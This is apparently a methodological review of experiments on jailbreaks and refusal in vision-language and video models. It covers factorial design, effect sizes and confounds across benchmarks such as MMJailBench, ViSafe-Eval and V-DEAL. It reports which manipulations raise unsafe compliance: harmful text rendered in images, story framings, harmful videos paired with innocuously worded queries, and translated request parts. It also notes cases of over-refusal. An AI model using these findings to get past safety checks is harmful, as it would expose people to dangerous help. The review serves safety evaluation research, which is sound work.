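A model can respond differently to text in an image than to the same text typed, even when it can read the image. In the study by Sun and colleagues, InternVL3-8B solved 78% of the mathematics problems when they were typed and 43% when they were in images. It solved 88% when it first transcribed each image and then received its own transcription as typed text, so it could read the problems well enough. Most of the models in the study wrote much shorter answers to images and skipped the intermediate steps. In a refusal experiment, shorter answers could contain less usable detail and so lower the measured rate of unsafe compliance, even if the model refused no more often.

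Testing each level of a factor separately can rule out an explanation before the main comparison. *Render Before Reading* (2026) used 21 pairs of conflicting harmless instructions, such as to reply in French or in German. Six models followed nearly every instruction when it came alone, whether typed or in an image, so inability to read the image could not explain a preference for typed instructions. When one instruction was typed and the conflicting one was in an image, the models were between 2 and 300 times as likely to follow the typed one.

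### Combinations that make no sense

Some cells of a factorial design are impossible, and others are possible but meaningless. A request cannot be rendered in an image when there is no image, and a still-or-video factor applies only when there is visual input. Li and colleagues use three queries, one of which is for the steps of the activity shown in the image. That query makes no sense without an image.

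The simplest solution is often to redefine the levels. A blank image can replace "no image", so that every query includes an image. Alternatively, the experimenter can merge several factors into one. Li and colleagues treat the presence of an image, its content and its lettering as a single factor with eight levels, so they don't need a cell for handwriting without an image. The experimenter then can't estimate separate main effects for presence, content and lettering, and has to compare particular levels instead.

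If the design still contains an impossible combination of factor levels, a main effect compares averages taken over different combinations. Suppose typed requests come with or without an image, while rendered requests are always inside one. The difference between their averages then mixes the effect of rendering with the effect of having an image. The experimenter should calculate the effect of rendering only from inputs with an image.

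### The distance between levels

A main effect is the change between two chosen levels of a factor, so its size depends on how far apart those levels are. In *VISTA-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-VL-8B correctly answered 76.0% of a set of knowledge questions when they were typed, 68.5% when they were rendered in Arial and 64.5% when they were rendered in a font that imitates handwriting. The effect of rendering is therefore 7.5 percentage points with Arial and 11.5 with the handwriting font. Accuracy also varied with font size and was lowest with the smallest letters.

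The measured effect of content also depends on how closely the harmless requests match the harmful ones. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o make harmful requests harmless with as few changes as possible, then rewrite the results in three steps, each further from the original. They tested these requests on models they had trained to refuse harmful ones. One version of Llama 3 refused 71.4% of the closest matches, and 70.6%, 64.3% and 45.4% after the three steps. If that model refused 95% of the harmful requests (a figure assumed here for illustration), the effect of content would be about 24 percentage points with the closest matches and 50 with the most distant ones.

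The change from a harmful request to its harmless twin and the change from typed text to an image of that text in Arial have no common unit. An experiment may therefore find that content matters more than modality only because the experimenter chose a wide range of content and a narrow range of modality. Experimenters can choose levels that cover the range a deployed model is likely to encounter, including intermediate levels. They should also name the levels when they report an effect, for example "from typed text to an image in 16-point Arial" rather than just "modality".

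### A worked case: translating parts of a request

The component-translation study of October 2026 shows that even a design with only two factors requires many of these decisions. Zhou and colleagues divided each harmful request into requesting words and a harmful operation. In the harmless sentence "Write a poem that praises the sea", the requesting words would be "Write a poem" and the operation "praises the sea". They assigned English, Chinese or Spanish to each part independently, which gives nine cells. They used software to translate each part separately and left the rest of the sentence in English in every cell.

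The table shows the number of translated spans (stretches of text) in each cell and, as an example, the rate of unsafe compliance for Mistral Small 4.

| | Operation in English | Operation in Chinese | Operation in Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requesting words in English | 0 spans, 11.1% | 1 span, 19.5% | 1 span, 22.6% |
| Requesting words in Chinese | 1 span, 18.9% | 2 spans, 23.7% | 2 spans, 25.3% |
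| Requesting words in Spanish | 1 span, 11.6% | 2 spans, 18.4% | 2 spans, 21.6% |

Each main comparison is between two cells that have one translated span each, in different parts of the request. For Spanish, one cell has the requesting words in Spanish and the operation in English, and the other has the reverse. Both cells use the same base request and the same foreign language.

In a pilot with English and Chinese, some requests ended in a qualifier, a phrase that adds a condition, and the qualifier took the language of the operation. Translating the operation in these requests therefore changed two spans, while translating the requesting words changed one. This affected 66 of the 137 requests. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, unsafe compliance in those requests was 13.2 points higher when the operation was translated than when the requesting words were, and there was no gap in the rest.

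That pattern suggests the extra span caused the gap, but the evidence is weak. The two groups contained different requests, and a request counted as a failure if either of two responses was unsafe. Using only the first response, the gaps were 5.7 points where the counts differed and 7.9 where they matched. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless removed the confounding from the main study by keeping every qualifier in English, so 28 of the requests in the final analysis keep an English qualifier even when the operation is translated.

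They also considered making the qualifier a third factor. Only 190 of the 370 requests in their pool had one, so almost half would have had empty cells. Dropping the requests without one would have changed the mix of subjects, because qualifiers appear in 39 of 53 copyright requests but only 6 of 21 requests in a general harm category.

### What the quality gates removed

Zhou and colleagues sampled 300 harmful requests and analysed 190. Three language models marked where the two parts of each request began and ended, and at least two had to agree on both parts, which left 245 requests. Then another language model, Claude Haiku 5.5, rated whether each translated version kept the original intent and was readable as a sentence. A request stayed in the analysis only if all nine versions passed, so that every cell would contain the same requests.

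Of the 55 requests that the second gate removed, 42 concerned copyright or chemical and biological topics. The sample began with 45 copyright requests; 28 passed the first gate and none passed the second. Claude Haiku rated even the untranslated English originals of 24 of those 28 as having lost their intent, although they were identical to the source, so bad translation was not the main reason they failed. The second gate also removed 14 of 17 chemical and biological requests because Claude Haiku returned empty replies for some or all of their versions.

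Requiring all nine versions keeps the comparison between cells fair, because no cell can have easier requests than another. But the results provide no evidence about copyright and very little about chemical and biological harm. An experimenter who uses gates like these should report how many requests on each subject pass each stage, as Zhou and colleagues do.

Selecting requests after the fact by how well the tested model understood them creates another problem, because translation itself affects understanding. When Zhou and colleagues kept only requests that Gemini had restated correctly in both versions, the effect of the swap fell from 5.3 to 4.6 points for Spanish and rose from 5.3 to 6.0 for Chinese. They treat this as a secondary check because the restriction also changes which requests are compared.

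### What the swaps showed

The outcome for each swap is the refusal rate when the requesting words are translated minus the refusal rate when the harmful operation is translated. A positive number means the model refused more often when the operation stayed in English.

| Model | Spanish swap | Chinese swap |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +5.3 points | +5.3 points |
| DeepSeek | +5.3 points | −0.5 points |
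| GPT-5.4-mini | +0.5 points | +1.6 points |
| Mistral Small 4 | +13.7 points | +2.6 points |

Gemini and DeepSeek formed the main study. None of their three swaps of about 5.3 points was statistically significant after the planned correction for testing several differences at once, so they are suggestive at best. Zhou and colleagues added the other two models after seeing these results, so that part is exploratory. Mistral's Spanish swap remained significant even when they corrected for the swaps and language differences of all four models together. Its 95% interval runs from 8.4 to 18.9 points, and the swap was 12.1 points when scored by a second judge.

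GPT-5.4-mini's estimates were near zero, but it refused between 97.4% and 99.5% of requests in every cell. Its refusal rate had so little room to vary that it could hardly have shown a swap as large as Mistral's.

The main effects show the same pattern. Translating the operation lowered Gemini's refusal rate by 8.3 points for Chinese and 6.7 for Spanish, and both effects remained significant after correction. Translating the requesting words had no detectable effect. However, each comparison is between a translated part and an untranslated one, so the number of translated spans also differs.

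Models may refuse more readily when harmful content is in English, but even with equal numbers of spans, the swaps cannot separate this effect from that of the operation's greater length. An experiment could separate them by using requests whose two parts are about the same length. It would also need matched harmless requests to show whether the effect is specific to harmful content. Zhou and colleagues found no clear effect from swapping in 50 harmless requests, but their estimates ranged from −8 to +6 points, and the sample was too small to settle the question.

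## Do models refuse because of the text, the image or the combination?

The text of a request usually has the largest effect on whether a vision-language model refuses it. Images matter too, even blank ones, but their effect varies between models and depends on the accompanying text. Models have the most trouble with requests whose text and image are each harmless alone but harmful together.

### Harmful pictures with harmful and harmless questions

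Li and colleagues tested ten open models on ViSafe-Eval, their benchmark that crosses image conditions with typed queries for 472 harmful aims. The table shows refusal rates for one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, in ten of the 24 cells.

| | Harmful request | Unrelated harmless question |
|---|---|---|
| No image | 97.0% | 2.0% |
| Blank image | 98.5% | 5.3% |
| Harmless photograph | 99.8% | 17.7% |
| Harmful picture | 98.1% | 25.4% |
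| Harmful request rendered as text | 98.1% | 42.9% |

Compared with no image, the harmful picture raises the refusal rate by 1.1 points for harmful requests and by 23.4 points for harmless questions. The interaction is therefore 1.1 − 23.4 = −22.3 points. In the same four cells, the query's main effect is about 84 points and the picture's is about 12.

The harmful picture multiplies the odds of refusal by about 17 for harmless questions and by about 1.6 for harmful requests. The interaction therefore also appears in log-odds, so the near-ceiling refusal rate for harmful requests without an image does not fully explain it.

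Much of the picture's effect on harmless questions does not depend on the picture being harmful. A randomly chosen harmless photograph raises the refusal rate from 2.0% to 17.7%, and a harmful picture raises it by only another 7.7 points. With the harmless photograph as the baseline, the interaction shrinks to −1.7 − 7.7 = −9.4 points.

Li and colleagues conclude that refusal depends mainly on the text, but the way they selected requests favours this conclusion. They kept a harmful aim only if at least eight of the ten models refused it as plain text, and they took the harmless questions from a pool that models almost always answered. The two kinds of text were therefore bound to have very different refusal rates. The selection also leaves out requests that models sometimes answer as text, where an image might make more difference. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions apply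 only to requests that models reliably refuse.

The paper names two exceptions to the general pattern, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-2B. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 90.7% of harmful requests without an image and 90.9% with a harmless photograph, but only 76.9% with a harmful picture. In about half of the cases where the harmful picture turned a refusal into an answer, the model mentioned the picture before complying. Qwen3-VL-2B refused more often with any image, from 85.6% of harmful requests without one to between 88.1% and 99.3% with one. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking could count as a third exception, since its refusal rate fell from 79.2% without an image to 67.8% with a harmful picture, although a blank image alone lowered it to 71.8%.

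Rendered text generally affects refusal more than a picture of a harmful scene does. When the typed query was a neutral instruction to list the steps of the activity in the image, all ten models refused more often if the image contained the harmful request as text. InternVL3.5-8B, for example, refused 89.2% of the time with rendered requests and 57.8% with harmful pictures. Li and colleagues infer that refusal depends on how much harmful text the model can read in the image. However, a written harmful request is also more explicit than a picture of a related scene, so the two conditions differ in how clear the harm is as well as in whether it appears as text or a picture.

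In a follow-up, the researchers searched the models for individual neurons that cause refusal. They found 48 to 130 per model for harmful text and at most nine for harmful images. Disabling the text neurons lowered refusal of harmful requests by 43 points on average, while disabling the image neurons changed it by about 1 point. Disabling the text neurons also lowered refusal by 20 points when only the image was harmful. Models may therefore use much of the same mechanism to refuse harmful text and harmful images, although this kind of search would miss a response to images spread over many neurons.

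### What a blank image does

Zhang and colleagues attached a blank white image to two sets of requests, 1,319 harmless ones that sound risky and 655 harmful ones. They tested 17 open models, five of them with reasoning mode both on and off, for a total of 22 settings. Qwen3-VL-2B refused 40.0% of the harmless requests without an image and 74.1% with the blank one. For a version of LLaVA-1.5, adding the blank image instead lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests from 61.8% to 29.3%.

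Having both sets makes it possible to separate a model's general readiness to refuse from its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Let $H$ and $F$ be the shares of harmful and harmless requests that the model refuses, and let $z$ convert a share into the corresponding point on a standard normal distribution, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Signal detection theory, a framework for studying yes-or-no decisions, defines two quantities:

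$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)].$$

A higher $d'$ means the model's refusals separate the two sets better. The threshold $c$ is lower when the model refuses more often across both sets. For Qwen3-VL-2B, the blank image lowered the threshold from −0.52 to −1.25 and $d'$ from 1.53 to 1.19.

These quantities correspond to the effects in a factorial experiment with two factors, the image and the content of the request. The fall in the threshold is the main effect of the image on the $z$ scale, and the change in $d'$ is the interaction. In percentage points, the interaction for Qwen3-VL-2B looks very large, because the image adds 6.7 points for harmful requests and 34.1 for harmless ones. On the $z$ scale it adds 0.56 and 0.90, so the model has mostly become stricter towards both. (The harmless requests are not twins of the harmful ones, so even the remaining interaction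 could come from differences in subject or wording.)

The blank image clearly moved the threshold in 17 of the 22 settings, making the model stricter in 10 and more permissive in 7. In 14 settings it clearly changed how often the model refused both harmful and harmless requests, and the two rates always moved in the same direction. Zhang and colleagues did not grade the answers for harm, so these are changes in refusal only.

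Neutral filler text controlled for the length that an image adds to the input. Across the 22 settings, the threshold shifts from a fixed amount of filler in place of the image correlated only weakly with those from the blank image (0.43), while the shifts from an everyday photograph correlated with them at 0.97. A second run, in 17 settings, used as many filler tokens as the image had. The blank image had a clear effect in 15 of these settings. The filler had a much smaller effect in nine of the 15 and the opposite effect in two. In the other four, the filler moved the threshold about as far as the image did or further, so the added length could explain the image's effect there.

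Zhang and colleagues' measurements agree fairly well with those of Li and colleagues where the two studies overlap, although Zhang's team presents its results as refuting the Li team's claim that refusal depends "primarily on the text query, not the image". The next table gives refusal rates for four models that both teams tested, first without an image and then with a blank one. Zhang and colleagues took their requests from OR-Bench.

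| Model | Harmful, ViSafe-Eval | Harmful, OR-Bench | Ordinary harmless, ViSafe-Eval | Risky-sounding harmless, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6% → 95.6% | 90.1% → 96.8% | 6.1% → 15.3% | 40.0% → 74.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0% → 98.5% | 96.9% → 98.5% | 2.0% → 5.3% | 50.3% → 77.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8% → 97.0% | 97.1% → 97.9% | 1.1% → 0.9% | 40.6% → 42.5% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3% → 91.2% | 95.4% → 89.6% | 3.0% → 3.3% | 31.5% → 27.8% |

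The main difference is in the harmless requests. Models almost never refuse the ordinary questions in ViSafe-Eval, so a change in their threshold for refusing barely changes how often they refuse. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the blank image raises the refusal rate by 3.3 percentage points for ordinary questions and 27.3 for risky-sounding ones, but it multiplies the odds of refusal by similar amounts, 2.7 and 3.4.

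The blank-image results show that an image can change refusal a great deal, but not that it matters more than the text. In all 22 settings, the blank image's effect on refusal of either harmful or harmless requests was smaller than the gap between the two without an image.

### Does framing matter more than the picture?

Wang and colleagues measured unsafe compliance rather than refusal. They ran all 16,320 combinations in MMJailBench on each of 16 models, and average rates ranged from 2.2% for GPT-5 to 78.4% for GLM-4.6V. They conclude that the framing of the request is the main source of variation. The table shows how much the average rate across models changes between the levels of each factor.

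| Factor | Levels compared | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | All six | 23.0% (system role) | 64.4% (story) | 41.4 points |
| Framing | Story, structured and academic only | 57.3% (academic) | 64.4% (story) | 7.1 points |
| Picture | Five kinds relevant to the request | 44.0% (professional role) | 46.7% (authorisation document) | 2.7 points |
| Picture | Relevant kinds and controls, in a separate comparison | 34.8% (no image) | 47.7% (authorisation document) | 13.0 points |
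| Carrier | Typed and rendered | 40.6% (rendered) | 50.7% (typed) | 10.1 points |

Framing has the largest range, at 41 points, but that range depends heavily on which framings the experiment includes. The three most successful framings differ by only 7 points. Most of the range comes from weaker framings, especially the one that gives the model a system role to play, which never succeeded against GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. The range for the picture factor depends just as much on the choice of levels. It is smaller than the carrier's when every picture is relevant to the request, and larger when "no image" is one of the levels.

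MMJailBench's six framings all disguise the request. Without a plainly worded version, the experiment can compare disguises but can't show how much a disguise helps. A model might even refuse the system-role version more often than the plain request, perhaps because that version resembles a familiar attack.

Ranges also tend to grow with the number of levels. The range Wang and colleagues report for the 272 base requests exceeds the range for framing in 14 of the 16 models. But each base request has only 60 inputs per model, compared with 2,720 for each framing, so its rate is noisier, and the highest and lowest of 272 noisy rates will be far apart even if the requests differ little. The share of the total variation that each factor explains would be a fairer measure, although it would still depend on the chosen levels. Framing does not always have the largest range even among the ways of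 presenting a request. For LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, the difference between typed and rendered instructions was 50.5 points, while the range for framing was 35.3.

Since the design contains every combination, it could show whether a story works better with a particular picture, or whether rendering the instructions weakens some framings more than others. Wang and colleagues mostly report averages for one factor at a time, though they break down the gap between typed and rendered instructions by harm category. That gap ranges from 5.8 points for unlicensed medical and legal advice to 12.5 points for disinformation. They don't report estimates of the interactions between framing, picture and carrier, so a developer can't tell from the published results whether the most successful framing is equally dangerous with every picture.

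The paper also emphasises pictures that suggest authority. In the comparison with control images, authorisation documents raised unsafe compliance by 13.0 points over no image, and identity credentials raised it by 10.5. But pictures of dangerous scenes raised it by 8.5 points, so most of the increase occurred even when the picture didn't suggest authority. In the main experiment, unsafe compliance averaged 46.7% with authorisation documents and 45.3% with dangerous scenes. Authorisation documents had the highest rate of the five kinds of picture in only 8 of the 16 models, and the lowest in Gemini 3 Flash. There is good evidence that relevant pictures weaken refusal on average, but much weaker evidence that authority has a special effect.

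Blank images, random noise and nature photographs raised the average rate by at most 2.2 points. Averaging over models can hide larger effects, such as those Zhang and colleagues found for blank images. In their data, the average threshold shift over the 22 settings is almost exactly zero because some models become stricter and others more permissive, but the average absolute shift is 0.42.

### Typed and rendered instructions

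In MMJailBench, models complied unsafely with 50.7% of typed instructions and 40.6% of rendered ones. Both versions came with a picture, so the presence of an image does not explain the difference. Misreading explains part of it. The judge marked 4.1% of responses to rendered instructions as misunderstandings, compared with 0.4% for typed ones. Excluding these cases changes the rates to 50.9% for typed instructions and 42.3% for rendered ones, which narrows the gap from 10.1 points to 8.6.

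That correction may be incomplete. The judge checks for signs such as a response that only transcribes the image or repeats the prompt, but if a model misreads an instruction and refuses it anyway, the refusal may show no sign of the mistake. The gap also varies widely between models, from more than 50 points for LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 to less than 1 point for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Other experiments had the opposite result. *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) gave three reasoning models written safety guidance along with harmful instructions. Moving the harm from the text to the image raised the attack success rate from 0% to 51.5% for LLaVA-CoT, from 2.0% to 21.0% for MiMo-VL-7B-RL and from 25.3% to 39.2% for R1-OneVision. The test used only 100 examples, but the increases for the first two models are too large to be sampling error.

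Li and colleagues found a similar tendency. Seven of their ten models refused less often, by 2 to 23 points, when the harmful request was in the image with the neutral typed instruction than when it was typed next to a blank image. This comparison does not isolate the effect of where the request appeared, because the typed instruction also changed.

Different baselines may explain the disagreement. Wang and colleagues used only requests with a framing meant to get past refusal, and about half of the typed ones succeeded, so rendering had plenty of room to lower the success rate. In *ViSafe-Eval* and *Safe in Its Own Words*, the models refused most of the typed requests, which left more room for rendering to weaken refusal. Rendering may make models less responsive to text in general, including persuasive framings and safety guidance. An experimenter could test this by crossing the carrier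 with plain and reframed requests, and with the presence or absence of safety guidance.

### Harm that exists only in the combination

Sometimes a text and an image are harmful only in combination. *VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rooftop photograph paired with a remark about wondering what it is like to fall, which together suggest a risk of self-harm. The paper's dataset has 8,187 image-text pairs. Human annotators rated the image, the text and the pair separately as safe, borderline or unsafe, and 17 of the 27 possible patterns of ratings occurred.

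Models classified pairs with about 90% accuracy when the image, the text and the pair were all unsafe, but with only 20–55% accuracy when the image and the text were each safe and the pair was unsafe. In 34% of the errors on pairs, the model had classified both parts correctly when it saw them separately, so a failure to recognise the picture or understand the text does not explain those errors. Models also often classified acceptable pairs as unsafe when one part was unsafe, as with educational questions about disturbing historical images.

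A model needs an interaction between text and image to handle these cases. Suppose it instead scored the text and the image separately and refused whenever the sum passed a threshold. If swapping the images of two harmful pairs makes both pairs harmless, the two harmless pairs together have the same total score as the two harmful ones, because the swap doesn't change the four scores. So if the model refuses both harmful pairs, it must also refuse at least one of the harmless ones.

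*VLSU* does not include such swaps, because each image appears only once. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) comes closer. In its benchmark, harm arises only from the combination of text and image, and the benchmark also includes harmless counterfactual versions. Models reliably identified the relevant evidence in each part but failed to connect it. Their predictions changed little when edits changed whether a pair was harmful.

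Both benchmarks mainly test whether models can recognise harm, and a model may recognise harm without refusing. Palaskar and colleagues also measured refusal, but only for two models and without separating pairs that are harmful only in combination from pairs in which the text or image is harmful by itself. With an instruction that stressed harmlessness, Gemini 1.5 Flash refused 90.8% of unsafe pairs and 34.7% of safe ones. With an instruction that stressed helpfulness, it refused 53.9% and 4.6%. Changing the instruction moved the signal detection threshold by about 1.3 and left $d'$ nearly unchanged (1.7 and 1.8), so the model refused less without a noticeable change in how well it distinguished unsafe pairs from safe ones.

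### Language and modality

In *Lingua-SafetyBench*, Shi, Shao and colleagues (2026) translated harmful image-text pairs into ten languages. They grouped the pairs by whether the harm is mainly in the image or mainly in the text. The attack success rates below are averages over 11 open models.

| | English and Chinese | Eight other languages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm mainly in the image | 34.4% | 31.7% | −2.7 points |
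| Harm mainly in the text | 44.1% | 47.9% | +3.8 points |

The effect of language changes sign, and the interaction is 3.8 − (−2.7) = 6.5 points. Shi and colleagues suggest that models have weaker safety training for text in the other languages, but also understand images less well when working in those languages, so they miss some harmful requests. Testing whether the models understood each input could check this explanation, much as Wang and colleagues tried to exclude misread instructions. Some models don't follow this pattern. Gemma 3 was more vulnerable in English and Chinese, and the Qwen3-VL models were more vulnerable in the other languages, wherever the harm was.

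Each row contains translations of the same pairs, so the requests are comparable across languages, but the two rows contain different pairs. The higher rates for harmful text and part of the interaction could therefore come from differences in subject matter or in how the researchers built each set. Shi and colleagues accept that their division is not a strict causal decomposition.

A smaller experiment on three of the models avoids this problem. It keeps the harmful text the same and changes only the image.

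| Image that comes with the harmful text | English and Chinese | Eight other languages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.1% | 28.2% |
| Random noise | 34.4% | 36.3% |
| Relevant harmless picture | 43.8% | 47.9% |

Compared with no image, the relevant picture raises the rate of unsafe compliance by 24.6 points in English and Chinese and 19.7 in the other languages. So even when the harm is in the text, a harmless picture can make unsafe compliance much more likely. In English and Chinese, an image of random noise alone accounts for 15.3 of the 24.6 points, but the models differ widely. Noise raises the rate from 23.9% to 51.3% for InternVL3.5, but by less than 2 points for Llama 3.2 Vision.

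Some of the difference between no image and a relevant picture may arise simply because the researchers wrote the questions to fit the pictures, and some questions refer to them directly. Without the picture, a model may ask for it or say that it cannot see one, and the judge would have no reason to count that response as unsafe. Removing the picture therefore changes the request as well as the modality.

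## How can the effect of motion be separated from what a video shows?

A video differs from a typed request in many ways besides movement. It shows people, objects and places that the text may not mention, adds many images to the input, and makes the input much longer. If a model answers more harmful requests when they come with a video, any of these differences could be the reason. Part of the effect may be unrelated to what the video shows, as with the blank images that Zhang and colleagues tested.

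Motion could affect a model's refusals in two ways. Movement of any kind might make the model refuse more or less often, even when the clip is harmless. Or the movement might make the clip harmful. A clip of someone taking a bottle from a shop shelf and slipping it into a coat shows a theft, but played backwards it shows someone putting the bottle back. An experimenter can study the first effect by comparing moving clips with still ones, but has to change what happens in the clip to study the second.

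Models usually receive a sample of frames rather than continuous video. For example, eight frames sampled evenly from a ten-second clip are 1.25 seconds apart. A quick movement can fall between two frames, so the experimenter should check that the sampled frames show it.

### Controls for motion

The table lists six versions of a clip that an experimenter can compare with the original.

| Version | What it removes | What it leaves uncontrolled |
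|---|---|---|
| One frame | All movement | Also removes what the other frames show and shortens the input |
| One frame, repeated to the length of the clip | All movement | Also removes what the other frames show |
| Same frames, sent as separate images | The video format | The order of events is still visible |
| Same frames, shuffled | The order of events | Makes the clip jumpy, and single frames may still show the harm |
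| Same frames, reversed | The direction of events | Some actions look the same backwards, and others become a different action |
| Same subject, different movement | The original movement | The new clip may also differ in objects, lighting or visual quality |

Using several of these inputs together can break the effect of a video into parts. Comparing a single frame with the same frame repeated shows the effect of the number of images and the length of the input. Comparing the repeated frame with the shuffled clip shows the effect of everything else the other frames show, plus any effect of jumpiness. Comparing the shuffled clip with the original shows the effect of order, again mixed with any effect of jumpiness, which the reversed clip can help rule out.

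Changing the movement while keeping the subject takes the most care, because making a second clip can change other things too. *Same Clip, Different Moment* (Vasileva, 2026) deals with a similar problem in testing whether models warn of road accidents because they notice the road user involved. Vasileva used a video editor to make two copies of each of 207 real clips, one without that road user and one where the road user was a different colour but moved in the same way. Just before impact, the six models warned 16 to 62 percentage points less often when the road user was missing.

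Vasileva also told the editor to change nothing, and it still altered a median of 11% of the pixels around the road user. Comparing an edited clip with the untouched original would have mixed these side effects with the effect of the removal. The outcome here was a warning rather than a refusal, and the edits removed an object rather than changing its movement, but both clips in a motion comparison should likewise come from the same tool. *SafetyPairs* (2025) takes a similar approach to still images, using an image editor to make pairs that differ only in the feature that makes one of them unsafe.

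### Clips built from a subject and a movement

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) made the clips in *Video-SafetyBench* in a way that would suit this kind of control. A language model turned a harmful request into a detailed description of a scene, and an image generator drew the scene. A vision-language model then described how the things in this subject image might move, and a video generator combined the image and the motion description into a ten-second clip. People checked every stage and had anything that did not match the harmful aim redone.

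The benchmark has 1,132 clips, each with a harmful query and a benign one. The harmful query states the aim openly. The benign query replaces the harmful words with a reference to the clip, such as "the device shown in the video", so it sounds innocent but asks for much the same thing.

Across 24 models, the average attack success rate was 39.1% for harmful queries and 67.2% for benign ones. The rate was higher for benign queries in every model, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (7.8% harmful, 19.9% benign) to LLaVA-Video-7B (77.7% and 84.5%). Both queries come with the same clip, so this gap comes from the text and does not measure the effect of motion.

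The benchmark can't separate the effect of the subject from the effect of motion either. Each subject image has only one motion description, written to fit the harmful aim, so the two always change together. The same procedure could produce a second, harmless motion description for each image, which would make motion a separate factor.

To study the effect of time, Liu and colleagues varied the number of frames given to four of the models. With benign queries, the attack success rate for Qwen2.5-VL-72B rose from 66.9% with one frame to 77.2% with 64. With harmful queries, the rate for LLaVA-Video-72B rose from 52.0% to 72.0%. Liu and colleagues attribute the increase to the temporal sequence, but using 64 frames also adds images and visual detail and makes the input much longer. Repeating one frame 64 times would have shown how much of the increase came from the number of images and the length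 of the input.

### Harmful videos with harmful and benign queries

*V-DEAL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) combined Video-SafetyBench with videos from two other benchmarks, for 5,020 samples in all. In its two-factor design, the query is either harmful or benign and comes with either a harmful video or no video. Six open models were tested, and a judge labelled each response as harmful, a refusal or safe. The table shows averages over the models.

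| | Harmful (attack success) | Refusal | Safe answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No video, harmful query | 14.2% | 77.0% | 8.8% |
| No video, benign query | 12.4% | 41.5% | 46.2% |
| Harmful video, harmful query | 35.84% | 53.05% | 11.1% |
| Harmful video, benign query | 48.33% | 14.22% | 37.4% |

With the harmful video, changing the query from harmful to benign raised attack success by 12.5 points and cut refusal by 38.8 points. Without a video, the same change lowered attack success by 1.8 points and cut refusal by 35.6 points. The interaction is therefore 14.3 points for attack success and about 3 points for refusal.

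Benign wording lowers the refusal rate by about the same amount with or without a video. The video mainly affects how often the model's answers are harmful when it does not refuse. Without the video, the benign query lacks its harmful part, and only 21% of these answers are harmful, compared with 56% when the video is included.

However, the refusal rates without a video may be misleading. With no video, Qwen2-VL-7B refused more of the benign queries (91.3%) than of the harmful ones (83.0%). It may often have replied that it could not see a video, and the judge may have counted this as a refusal.

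The averages also hide large differences between models. With the harmful video, switching to the benign query raised attack success by 27.6 points for MiniCPM-o-4.5 and by only 2.1 for InternVideo2.5. For MiniCPM-V-4.5, it lowered attack success by 9.0 points.

Zhang and colleagues then checked whether the models had failed to understand the videos. The models identified the setting, visible weapons, physical contact and number of people with an average accuracy between 81% and 96%, but a model could get these details right without recognising the harm. In a more direct check on 300 of the videos, the models' accounts of the harmful intent at least partly matched a reference answer in 90% of cases. Poor understanding therefore can't explain most of the failures, although a model that recognises harm when asked about the video may still overlook it while answering a different question.

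The researchers also measured how closely each model's internal state resembled the states that accompany refusal. In all six models, the resemblance was weaker for a harmful video with a benign query than for a harmful query alone. They conclude that the models recognise harm in a video but do not reliably refuse as a result.

### What the missing conditions would show

Every video in *V-DEAL* is harmful, and the models receive all of them as moving clips. Adding a video to a benign query raised attack success by 36 points, but this increase combines the effects of the video's harmful content, the presence of any visual input, the number of frames and the motion.

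Testing harmless videos would show whether harm in a video makes the models refuse at all. In four of the six models, the internal state was closer to refusal with a harmful video and a benign query than with the benign query alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these models detected the harm to some extent, but a harmless video might have had the same effect. *Beyond Behaviour* (2026) reports a similar problem in robot-control models. Their apparent internal response to harmful events shrank to about a third of its size after the researchers controlled for how much objects moved and changed in appearance, so part of it was a response to visual change.

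Testing models on still frames would show whether the weakness is specific to video. It may not be, since models also fail when the harm is in a still image. Other video benchmarks have similar gaps. *HarmVideoBench* (2026) tests how well models understand harmful videos but includes no harmless ones, so it can't measure false alarms.

### Testing the diagnosis with a prompt

If a model recognises the harm but does not act on it, telling it to act should help. Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding instructions to examine the video and base the decision on what it shows, while keeping the model weights, videos and queries the same. With these instructions, attack success averaged 0.8% on half of the samples with harmful videos and benign queries, compared with 48.3% on the full set without them. Adding eight worked examples lowered the rate to 0.1%.

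This fits the diagnosis, but besides directing the model's attention to the video, the instructions tell it to be very cautious, to avoid step-by-step answers on any risky topic and to refuse when unsure. All eight worked examples end in a refusal. General caution alone might have had the same effect, and Zhang and colleagues did not test the cautious instructions without the part about the video.

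They did not check false refusals either. They tested the instructions only on harmful videos, where a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. With the worked examples, InternVideo2.5 refused all 2,510 requests, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused only 26% and gave safe answers to nearly all the rest. Running the same instructions with harmless videos would show whether the models had learned to tell harmful videos from harmless ones or had become stricter in general.

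### Moving and static videos

Among studies of models' responses, *Jailbreaking Multimodal Large Language Models using Multi-Clip Video* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing motion. Its eight-second videos each show four short scenes related to a harmful request, with the request written at the bottom. The researchers compared these videos with the same frames sent as separate images, and with a static video that showed only the written request. The table gives attack success rates.

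| Model | Frames as separate images | Static video, text only | Original moving video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.5% | 67.5% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 58.0% | 72.7% | 73.2% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 46.7% | 64.9% | 65.3% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 32.8% | 39.5% | 50.7% |

Sending the frames as a video rather than as separate images raised attack success by 15 to 30 points. Both versions show the same things, so the difference probably comes from how the models process the video format. Even without movement, the static video succeeded more often than frames of the moving scenes sent as separate images, which supports this explanation.

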